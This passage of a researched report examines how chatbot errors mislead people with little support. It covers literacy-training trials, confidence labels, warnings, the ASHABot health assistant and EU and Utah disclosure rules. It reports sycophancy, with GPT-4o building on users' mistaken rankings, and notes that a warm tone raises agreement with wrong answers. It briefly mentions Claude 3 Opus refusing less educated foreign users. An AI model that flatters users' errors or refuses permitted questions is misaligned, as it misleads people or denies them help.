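Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who knew much less about chatbots. The 60 participants, whose average age was 50, ranked items by importance in imagined survival situations, discussed their list with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. Everyone watched a short video on AI that covered its tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other 32 learned to keep their own opinions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and demand evidence.

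After the second kind of training, GPT-4o was less likely to repeat a participant's wrong items in the same positions. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups received some training, the study can't show how either kind compares with no training.

For people who know little about their subject, a more important finding is that participants who started with worse lists got worse advice, because the model tended to build on whatever they gave it. Better prompting did not remove that disadvantage, but changes to the model itself might.

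### Length, practice, feedback and outcome

| Study | Lesson | Practice and feedback | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 4-minute text | None | Accepting right and wrong answers | More under-reliance, no reliable fall in over-reliance |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | Own use of the chatbot, no marking | Quality of final decisions | No detectable gain |
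| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | None | Intentions | Fewer risky questions |
| Fan and colleagues | Online game | Feedback after every choice | Giving in to persuasion | 42% lower odds |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | 2-hour workshop | Pupils tried out and revised questions | Behaviour and scores two days later | Better judgement, modestly better scores |
| Li and colleagues | 2.5-hour lesson | Short exercises | Recorded behaviour | Better on facts, hardly changed on references |

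Practice with feedback looks more promising than reading or watching, which fits the idea that people learn only from the errors they discover. But the table is weak evidence for this, because the lessons with practice were mostly longer and also differed from the others in what they taught and whom they taught. No study here compared two lessons that differed only in practice or feedback.

The two studies are even harder to compare because they measured different outcomes. Ayre and colleagues' animation might have looked no better than the Estonian text if participants had been asked to judge real answers, and the text might have looked like a success if Puppart and Aru had asked only about intentions.

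### Feeling literate

Many programmes measure success by asking people how much they have learned, but self-ratings are a poor guide to behaviour. Among the French pupils, the correlation between final scores and answers to a questionnaire about AI was only .01. The questionnaire is an imperfect test because it covered attitudes and trust as well as knowledge, and nobody had validated it for that age group. A questionnaire about pupils' awareness of their own thinking predicted their scores no better, with a correlation of .04.

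The Estonian readers felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but overall they made mistakes on 43% of puzzles, compared with 37.5% for the other group. Before the lesson, all of Li and colleagues' students said they knew LLMs can be inaccurate, but they could not explain in any depth how or why. This fits Fernandes and colleagues' earlier finding that people who gave themselves high ratings for technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more.

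Many evaluations still rely on self-ratings alone. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports on one-off workshops in three government schools, where 205 pupils answered a questionnaire before and 163 after. It measured changes in self-reported knowledge and confidence, so it can't show whether the pupils became harder to mislead.

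Tests with right and wrong answers are better, but their results don't always agree. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes AI training for US Navy personnel and people from community colleges. Most people in the first group had only a high-school education. Trainees' scores rose on quizzes about each unit but not reliably on two general tests of AI literacy. Either the trainees learned facts that did not carry over, or the general tests did not pick up what the course taught.

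### Courses for people with the least help

Very little of this research includes people who are poor, isolated or new to a country. Organisations that work with these groups have started teaching them about AI but have rarely measured the results.

In England, the government gave £310,400 to a project that ran in 121 libraries, including those in largely rural Northumberland, from November 2025 to March 2026. The project was for older people, low-income families and disabled people, according to Libraries Connected's *Innovating in Trusted Spaces*. It produced a guide to AI and misinformation for library staff and set up a network for them to share ideas, but the Libraries Connected account includes no figures on what library users learned.

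The UK charity Good Things Foundation's *Developing AI Literacy With People Who Have Low Or No Digital Skills* describes research it commissioned in 2024 to test ways of teaching this group. The charity's *Regional meet-up* (2026) passed on advice from community organisations, councils and health services. They said that people seldom ask about AI unprompted, and that lessons work best when they solve an everyday problem, such as writing a complaint to the council or translating for refugees and asylum seekers. They also recommended teaching what hallucinations are. Their advice draws on useful practical experience, but they did not test it.

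The University of Edinburgh's Futures Institute ran four group sessions in Edinburgh in July 2026 with members of a charity for vulnerable adults. Ten community hubs in Australia teach disabled people, older people and people from linguistic minorities about AI. ADM+S's *Community Learning for Inclusive AI* describes a research project that is still evaluating the hubs.

Only three programmes for older or disadvantaged adults seem to have published any outcome data, and none tested how well people judge a chatbot's answers.

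The first used a chatbot called Litti to teach people about AI. Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff (2025), in *We need to avail ourselves of [GenAI] to enhance knowledge distribution*, tried it for about an hour with 12 residents of an assisted-living centre in the United States, whose average age was 81. Their self-rated AI literacy rose, but the rise could be due to chance. Nine of the 12 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the group was hardly under-resourced. One participant, a retired eye doctor, confirmed that the chatbot's advice on dry eyes was good, which someone without that background could not have done. Another worried that making people comfortable with AI might leave them less cautious.

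The second, in *Evaluating the Use of Generative AI Videos for Health Self-Management*, taught older adults to use AI-generated health videos. In interviews, 20 of them said they had gained confidence and wanted more instruction.

The third was a British pilot by Google that measured how often people used AI. According to Enterprise Nation's *Workers using AI save 122 hours a year*, the share of women aged 55 and over who used AI weekly rose from 17% before training to 56% three months later. Google presents this as narrowing a gap, which it does for people who were missing out on a useful tool. But regular users tend to trust chatbots more, so a course that only increases use could also increase over-reliance.

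Better evidence may be coming. Li and McDonough (2025), in *Generative AI, Digital Skills, and Mental Wellbeing*, registered a trial with about 500 disadvantaged adults taking digital-skills classes in Massachusetts, where randomly selected classes get an extra AI module. It was due to end in May 2026 and has posted no results. Its main outcomes are learning, life satisfaction and anxiety, so it won't directly measure whether people become harder to mislead either. Bosley, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *AI Literacy and Development*, planned to teach AI literacy in Peru through a mobile app and have not reported results yet.

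A trial in Chongqing, China, comes closest to testing whether teaching people about AI makes them harder to mislead. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, randomised 24 classes of vocational students (480 people). Over four weekly sessions, some classes learned a routine for making decisions with AI advice, with less help each time. After that help had ended, one of the tests gave students ten pieces of advice, some sound and some with factual errors, missing constraints or too little information, and scored how they handled each. The trial is complete, but its results are not yet public. Xiong registered it only afterwards, and more students missed this test in the comparison group (17 of 120) than in the trained group (6 of 120). Vocational students in a large city are also very different from the people with the least help.

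### Teaching judgement without teaching AI

Schools with few resources can teach critical thinking. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* reviews three randomised trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students. Over a school term, teachers gave ten lessons on how to judge health claims, using lesson plans that they could open on a phone and teach with only a blackboard. At the end of the term, the share of students who passed a critical thinking test was about 33 percentage points higher in the schools that had the lessons.

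That is a large effect for ten lessons, but the test closely matched what the lessons taught and did not measure what students did when they were ill. It also did not include chatbots, whose false answers may lack the warning signs that students learn to look for in an advertisement or a neighbour's story. Students can still ask what evidence supports a claim, whatever its source.

People may also learn more when the teaching comes through a group they trust. Stanford University describes a project that taught people skills such as lateral reading, which means opening other websites to see what they say about a source. Everyone improved, but those who came through community groups they trusted improved more than those who came through an online survey. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so trust is only one possible explanation.

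Teaching can also reach people on the phones they already use. WBG Institute's *Episode 39. How a WhatsApp Game Helped People Resist Health Misinformation* discusses a randomised study in Jordan in which a game played with a WhatsApp chatbot improved people's ability to tell credible from misleading content. The game worked better than giving people information, just as practice seems to work better than reading in the AI lessons.

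## What can the makers and providers of chatbots do?

The companies that make chatbots, and the clinics, charities and councils that offer them to the public, can change what every user sees, while lessons help only the people who take them. They can mark doubtful answers, show evidence, display warnings, limit what the chatbot will answer or provide human support. Some of these measures still require users to have skill, time or mobile data, so they may be least useful to the people most at risk.

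### Signals of confidence

A chatbot can show its confidence in an answer as a label, a percentage or a phrase. This adds just one line for the user to read, but it helps only if the stated confidence is high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong.

In the largest test of such signals, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly each saw a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, which for the drug was a starting dose five times too high. Below the answer was either no indicator or one of five: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons for sources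 with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers.

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence signal, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Answers with a high-confidence signal also averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. The signal and the answer's actual accuracy therefore each made a difference of only 0.15 points. There was no sign that the signal worked differently on right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence signal on a wrong answer makes it more believable.

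A rough calculation shows how much a maker could gain. If a signal shifts belief by 0.15 points, it widens the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers by

0.15 × (share of right answers marked high − share of wrong answers marked high)

Perfect confidence signals would double the gap, from about 0.15 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale. If a chatbot marked 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones as high-confidence, the gap would grow by 0.06 points.

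The experiment measured what people thought of an answer, not whether they would have acted on it, so it can't show how often people would rely on chatbots too much or too little. A screenshot with nothing at stake may also have given people little reason to look at the label. But they had to spend at least 30 seconds on it, which is probably longer than most people spend on a label in everyday use.

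Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The fall was larger among people who had seen a high-confidence signal, so Warren and colleagues suggest that makers err on the side of caution.

People also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. In interviews with eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

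Explaining the AI's stated certainty may not help much. In an experiment with about 200 people, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, but adding an explanation did not change their confidence.

Marking doubtful passages can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more right answers, as it did in an earlier experiment cited by Warren and colleagues. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses also over-relied on it less but rejected more of its right answers.

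### Evidence beside the answer

Showing evidence works better than stating confidence, at least when the evidence is good. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had 560 American adults each judge nine answers from language models. A third of the answers were right, a third slightly wrong and a third badly wrong. One group saw only the question and answer, another also saw the top three Google results for the question, and the third group had to run their own search and upload a screenshot.

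| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Answer only | Google results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Right minus badly wrong | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.53 |

Both kinds of search made people more doubtful of wrong answers without making them more doubtful of right ones. Only people who searched for themselves believed the right answers more, although the two sets of results were equally relevant and accurate. Nahar and colleagues think people may discount evidence that a system supplies to support its own answers.

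Even when they could see search results, people rated the slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale. The conditions were favourable, since about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer and the researchers had left out obscure questions. Someone asking in Amharic about a local clinic would probably find much less.

Björkegren and colleagues found in Sierra Leone that searching the web takes far more data than a chatbot's reply. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to quote the relevant passage from its source next to each claim. This would use very little data, and users wouldn't have to open another page, but they would still have to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

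Participants in both search groups rated the language model about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 in the group without search results. This gives makers that judge features by user satisfaction an incentive to drop search results, even though they help people catch mistakes.

Showing people the evidence for a chatbot's answers may also change how much they trust it without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks an answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but relied on it about as much.

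People can also use a checking tool without consulting a second source. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking option, but those with the most trust in the chatbot tended to check its answers by asking it again.

### Warnings

A warning is the cheapest measure for a provider, but the evidence that warnings work is mixed. The small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not reduce trust, and disclaimers were not consistently linked to caution in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. Warnings had better results in two of the three experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026).

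Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They decided whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells, with a recommendation from a simulated AI above each image. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, always those with one particular mixture of cells. The table gives participants' error rates on those ten.

| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors without the message | Errors with it |
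|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 30% | 17% |
| 3 (243 adults) | The same general warning | 35% | 32% |

The first two messages contain the same information, but only the one about errors produced a statistically reliable improvement, and only in the second half of the assisted images. The difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance. The general warning that had worked in the second experiment made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Another group, who worked without AI, made errors on 4% of these images, and even the warned participants had an error rate eight times as high.

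The task was about as favourable to warnings as possible, because participants could check every recommendation by looking at the image. This may also explain why the warnings did not noticeably increase errors when the AI was right. A person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has no image to check, so a warning tells them to verify the answer without giving them a way to do it.

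Knowing how often a system fails doesn't let people identify its failures either. In the first experiment, people who received no figures estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but they followed its wrong advice most often.

Vicente and Matute also had everyone continue without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning then made errors on 24% of the images it used to get wrong, compared with 15% for those who had seen the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings stop people from absorbing a machine's mistakes, which may be true, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically reliable.

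If providers publish error rates, they should use plain terms. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on a standard benchmark could mean to an everyday user, and call for simple summaries of expected performance. A statement such as "About one in five of its answers on voting rules are incomplete or wrong" would be more useful. The first experiment gives some reason to give the error rate rather than the success rate.

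### When a measure widens the gap

Suppose a provider adds a link to an official source under every answer, and anyone who opens it discovers the error. In the earlier invented example, 30 people in group A and 75 in group B were misled. If half of those in group A open the link, but only a fifth of those in group B do because they pay for data by the megabyte or read the language slowly, 15 people in group A and 60 in group B remain misled.

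| Invented figures | Misled in group A | Misled in group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 30 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Link to an official source | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| Half as many wrong answers | 15 | about 38 | 2.5 |

The link helps both groups but widens the gap between them. Halving the number of wrong answers keeps the ratio the same and spares more people in group B, because it doesn't depend on users doing anything. The widening gap is a reason not to rely on links alone, but it isn't a reason to withhold the link, since fewer people in both groups are misled.

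Tests of these measures seldom show who benefits. Warren and colleagues matched their sample to the US population on education, but they analysed the results by topic, correctness and type of signal, not by education. For a related survey, they turned away 1,586 people who used chatbots less than once a month. These people may need help most. Nahar and colleagues did not adjust their results for education, but they did adjust for how much people enjoy analytical thinking. Those who enjoy it more were better at recognising badly wrong answers, but no better at recognising slightly wrong ones.

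Changes to the chatbot itself require nothing from the user. Makers could start by making its tone less warm, since participants in *The Decision to Verify* agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. Makers could also stop models from building on a user's mistakes, a problem that better prompting did not solve in Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment.

### A chatbot that can say it doesn't know

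A provider can also restrict a chatbot to material that experts have approved. Microsoft Research and the Indian nonprofit Khushi Baby did this with ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant for the village health workers known as ASHAs. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it and what happened when 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan used it for 107 days.

An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi. ASHABot searches a collection of documents chosen by doctors, mainly government training manuals and guidelines, and GPT-4 writes an answer from what the search finds. If the documents don't contain an answer, ASHABot replies that it doesn't know and sends the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. When at least three have given usable replies, it sends the majority answer to the ASHA. Doctors approve any new answer before it joins the collection.

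Khushi Baby gathered 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The first version of the document collection could not answer 76 of them, so the team added documents. Khushi Baby's staff then tried 374 questions. They judged 273 replies accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete and 9 wrong, and the other 75 were "I don't know". Excluding the "I don't know" replies, about 3% of the answers were wrong. Three of the nine errors came from inconsistencies in the government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. Two doctors who reviewed samples of the answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

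During the trial, the ASHAs asked 1,612 health questions, and ASHABot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them (16%). The human back-up mostly failed. The system sent the 15 nurses 6,915 requests for help, and they agreed to answer 1,491. They reached a consensus on only 19 questions, after an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The nurses got nothing extra for this work, and some thought the questions too basic. Others feared that a wrong answer, or an admission that they didn't know, would count against them. Many questions also lacked essential details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the nurses had no way to ask for them through the system.

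ASHAs who got no answer acted according to how urgent the question was. One who had accidentally given an infant too much iron syrup asked a local health officer, who reassured her. Another, who wanted a list of hospitals offering free treatment under a government scheme, sent her patients to the two she already knew. ASHAs who were only curious usually let the matter drop. This was sensible, but it depended on having a handbook, a nurse or a doctor to turn to, and someone alone at home may have none of these.

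When ASHABot did answer, the ASHAs often passed its reply straight on to the women they served. One read out its dietary advice to a pregnant woman with anaemia. Another showed its reply to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning.

A third ASHA had accidentally given two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot, which told her she could give the missed doses the following month, and she stopped worrying about the babies. She said there are questions she doesn't take to nurses or doctors. ASHAs valued the chatbot partly because nobody scolded them for not knowing something. But because these exchanges are private, nobody more experienced sees the question or the reply.

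At first, the ASHAs tested ASHABot with questions they could already answer, and sometimes checked its replies with nurses or in handbooks. They checked less as the replies kept proving right. If ASHABot and a nurse disagreed, they were more inclined to believe ASHABot, partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. They also trusted it more because it told them when it could not answer a question. Ramjee and colleagues conclude that some ASHAs relied on it too much, even though their training had warned them that it could be wrong.

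ASHABot answered about 1,350 health questions during the trial. At the 3% error rate of the earlier test, about 40 of those answers would have been wrong. In interviews, the ASHAs recalled only two replies that contradicted what they knew. The same ASHA reported both and rejected them, but ASHABot was right each time. Either its errors had become much rarer or the ASHAs missed nearly all of them. The paper gives no count of wrong answers in the field, so it is unclear which. The researchers interviewed only active users, and most of the researchers worked for the two organisations that built ASHABot.

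Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports that the service later grew to 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages. It says the nurses' answers came back "within hours", although they took 59 hours on average in the trial, and it gives no error rate. If ASHABot failed on 15% of those messages, as it did in the trial, the nurses would have had about 3,600 questions to answer, each needing replies from at least three of them.

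In the Ghanaian system described in *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a government adviser checks every AI draft before the farmer relies on it, and the farmer can call the adviser from the app. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that the check increased their trust, though this doesn't show that the advisers caught errors. Checking every draft takes more of the advisers' time than answering only the hard questions, but farmers don't need any skill in judging AI. Their main complaint was the poor mobile network.

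### Simpler language, voice and local languages

The chatbots' health answers in the BMJ Open audit were as hard to read as university texts, and people can't use a correct answer they don't understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly gave 4,563 people either original texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance or versions simplified by a language model. People who read the simplified versions did better on multiple-choice comprehension tests, whether or not they could look back at the text.

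The original texts were published material, not chatbot answers. Simplifying a false answer makes it easier to understand but doesn't correct it. Simplification can also remove an important condition, such as an exception for pregnant women, so Google's method is designed to keep as much of the content as possible.

Better understanding may also bring more trust, whether or not the chatbot is reliable. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), a study aimed at low- and middle-income countries, gave 20 people with low health literacy a health sensor and a WhatsApp assistant that explained its readings by text or voice. After four days, they rated both their understanding of their health data and their trust in AI 0.55 points higher. The study had no comparison group, and all the participants were used to digital technology.

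More than half of the women in the poorest fifth of India's population cannot read at all, according to a survey cited in *FormBharo* (2026). The FormBharo project is piloting a voice agent that enrols low-income mothers in rural Maharashtra in a care programme for pregnancy and the months after birth. The agent talks with each mother in Hindi by phone, so she doesn't need to read, type or know anything about AI. A language model picks out the details the form needs, and fixed rules check them.

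*FormBharo* also cites one of the few tests to report results by literacy. In that 2009 test, both low-literate and literate users completed more tasks with a well-designed speech system than by pressing phone keys. The test predates LLMs and did not measure whether wrong answers misled people.

Voice input introduces its own errors. The ASHAs sent 470 voice messages and only 251 typed ones, and ASHABot sometimes transcribed the voice messages wrongly. It once turned a question about a baby's slow breathing into one about a slow mother-in-law, because the Hindi words sound alike, though GPT-4 still interpreted it correctly. When ASHABot replied "I don't know" to a voice message, it showed its transcript so the ASHA could spot any mistake and ask again. This doesn't help someone who can't read. After seeing such errors, some ASHAs stopped using voice for important questions, such as which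 vaccine to give.

The ASHAs sent most of their messages, 1,040 in all, by tapping on follow-up questions that ASHABot suggested. They found such questions hard to formulate themselves. Suggested questions may help people who don't know which details matter, though the questions can't include facts about a patient that the chatbot has never been told.

### Testing with the people who will use it

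Some faults appear only when real people use a system. Khushi Baby's staff found that ASHABot translated the word "ASHA" as "hope", which led to "I don't know" replies, and that its Hindi sounded "too pure". They rated GPT-4's translations easier to understand than the standard translation software's, so the team switched to GPT-4. In the American city with the emergency text line, native speakers found similar faults only after the undisclosed machine translation was in use.

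A community can also help decide what a chatbot is for. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, interviewed 10 LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan about hostility on social media, ran design workshops with 8 and had 11 try the resulting chatbot. Participants wanted help interpreting and describing their own experiences rather than a machine to speak for them. The evaluation recorded their reactions, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot was wrong.

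The people who tested ASHABot before its release were also stand-ins, mostly Khushi Baby's own staff, and they missed a problem that soon arose among the ASHAs. A few ASHAs believed a person was answering them. One typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot would read it. Another avoided asking about domestic violence in case someone traced the question back to her. Staff who knew how the system worked were unlikely to make these assumptions.

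## Who should be responsible for preventing the harm?

A provider can tell people that they are talking to a machine, test a chatbot in their language or have an adviser check its drafts. These measures cost money, and companies and councils may not pay for them unless they have to. Governments could require them to, or could concentrate on teaching people to judge answers for themselves. This choice also affects who bears the loss when someone acts on a bad answer.

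### The case for literacy

People who put literacy first point out that every chatbot makes mistakes. Most people will use many chatbots over a lifetime, including some from companies that ignore the rules, and a habit of checking answers helps with all of them. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that the public has taken up LLMs enthusiastically, often without knowing much about their flaws.

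Warnings are a weak substitute for generative-AI literacy because people stop noticing them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call this "banner blindness". Relying on literacy also arguably gives people more freedom, because informed users can decide when a doubtful answer is good enough, whereas a company that fears lawsuits may refuse everyone's legal and medical questions.

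The main objection to relying on teaching is that nobody has shown it protects the people with the least help. Few trials have tested people on both right and wrong chatbot answers, and a short teaching text made Estonian students reject more of the right ones. Even a good lesson leaves out the knowledge that matters most, because someone who has learned that chatbots invent deadlines still doesn't know their own deadline.

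### The case against blaming users

Economists use the term credence good for something whose quality buyers can't observe directly, such as a car repair or medical treatment. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites research that applies the idea to advice from algorithms. Users judge the advice by signs such as fluent language, a professional design and a confident tone. In medicine, countries usually deal with this problem by licensing doctors rather than teaching patients to diagnose themselves.

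Bertina and Shakeri also argue that when a chatbot acts as an adviser, nobody is clearly answerable for the advice, because responsibility is spread across designers, service providers, regulators and the user. But it is the user who misses the deadline or takes the wrong dose. Calling this a literacy problem makes it easier for the other three to leave it with the user.

Critics also object to describing communities by what they lack. The emergency line's translator couldn't handle messages from Nepali speakers who text in the Latin alphabet, though they read and write well. Goutham and Gu (2026), in *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work*, follow earlier researchers who want AI teaching to build on what learners already bring. They interviewed 23 students and recent graduates of Indian engineering and computing programmes, whose colleges had offered no general framework for using AI. Lecturers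 set their own rules, and students taught one another how to use the tools.

These students were at established institutions, so they had more support than most of the people at risk. But their experience shows how responsibility can fall to users by default. This arrangement has limits, since many of the students doubted they were ready for workplaces that expect them to use AI.

The argument for holding providers responsible also has weaknesses. If a company had to pay for every wrong answer in Amharic, the cheapest response might be to stop answering in Amharic. Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated foreign users show what such caution can look like. Providers also can't prevent every bad outcome, because some answers are harmful only in a particular person's circumstances, as with the Kenyan shopkeepers who followed advice to cut their prices. Bertina and Shakeri themselves think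 developer liability alone is not enough.

Different parties can act at different steps between a question and the harm. Only the chatbot's maker can reduce the number of errors in its Amharic answers, and only the council can decide whether its advice centre stays open. Users can notice a mistake or check an answer, but both take knowledge, time or money that they may not have. This is a reason to put the main duty on chatbot makers and public services where mistakes are serious and hard to check, and to treat lessons as an addition.

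### Whose literacy the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into use under their own name. Deployers use an AI system under their authority. Someone using a chatbot for private purposes is neither. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, includes the skills and knowledge of people affected by AI systems, but the duty in Article 4 is much narrower.

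Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the systems on their behalf. A hospital that gives its receptionists a chatbot must therefore take steps to train them. It must consider its patients when planning the training, but it doesn't have to teach them anything. OpenAI likewise has no duty under this article to teach people who use ChatGPT at home.

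Article 4 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025 in a stricter form that required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, that would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

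The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the duty but weakened it. Organisations need only "take measures to support" literacy and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Parliament passed the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The EU published it on 24 July, to take effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

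The lawmakers' stated reason was that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most. They added that literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The learning platform AI Campus welcomes the result in *EU AI Act* (2026) because it keeps the duty in some form.

The change matters little to most people who ask a chatbot for help at home, since neither version of Article 4 gave them any right to be taught. It could still affect them indirectly, because a benefits officer with less training may pass on more of a chatbot's mistakes. Such a duty is meant to reach staff like the officials who bought a translation system for an emergency line without any evaluation data. The new Article 4 also obliges the Commission and national governments to help, but the help is for providers and deployers.

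### Teaching the public, and paying for it

Teaching the public therefore depends on schools, charities and public money. International organisations have described what people should learn. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published separate AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025.

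Such frameworks can spare each school from writing its own syllabus, but they do little for adults who left school decades ago. In Savoldi and colleagues' survey, users aged 65 or over stood out for seeking medical advice from chatbots. The omnibus also mentions the EU's Digital Competence Framework for Citizens, which includes adults, but only as something the Commission and national governments could take into account. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, describes a repository of AI-literacy practices, but the repository is for organisations that want to improve their own literacy.

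A framework also doesn't provide money for teachers. The English library project received £310,400 for 121 libraries, or about £2,600 each for five months of work.

The United States had planned to spend far more on digital skills in general. The Digital Equity Act of 2021 provided $2.75 billion to help people get online and use the internet well. The groups it named included low-income households, older and disabled people, rural residents, ethnic minorities and people with limited English. These are largely the same people who are likely to have nobody to correct a chatbot's mistakes. In May 2025 President Trump called the act unconstitutional and said he was ending it, and the Commerce Department cancelled grants. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that lost its own grant, sued in October 2025.

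The grants were not for AI lessons, and digital-skills classes might not have made anyone better at judging a chatbot's answers. But many of these people would get an AI lesson through such classes, as in the Massachusetts trial that adds an AI module to existing courses. Governments that prefer literacy to regulation have to pay for teaching, or they leave people to cope alone.

### The duty to say that it is a machine

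Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their chatbots there. According to the European Commission, one of its purposes is to prevent over-reliance.

The Commission's guidelines interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. A provider can't rely on it if the general public can use the chatbot and its likely users include children, older people or people with low AI literacy. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough disclosure, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant" or a statement that only mentions the technology, such as "this system uses LLMs".

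One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission thinks regular reminders are likely to be necessary where users are more easily misled, such as in legal assistance and health advice. It also recommends simple wording for people with low digital literacy.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) put the burden of low literacy on the company, which has to design for users who may not recognise a machine. This would help the Indian health workers who thought a person was answering their questions. The Commission approved the guidelines' content in July, and its web page now describes them as adopted. They are not binding, however, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

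The duty concerns what the user is talking to, so a chatbot can comply with it and still give false answers. It also covers only systems that interact directly with people, and the guidelines list automated translation tools among those that don't. A European emergency line with a hidden automated translator like the American one would probably not have to disclose it under this rule.

Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks may help websites and researchers trace AI material, but a person reading a chatbot's reply can't see them.

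National authorities enforce most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's AI Office enforces it when the same company makes both the chatbot and its underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

### Disclosure and liability elsewhere

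Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024. Since it was amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers generally has to disclose this only if the consumer clearly asks. This makes customers responsible for finding out, and people who don't suspect that they are talking to a machine won't ask. In some high-risk conversations, licensed professionals have to disclose it without being asked. The act is stricter on liability, because a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection law can't defend itself by saying that the AI made the misleading statement.

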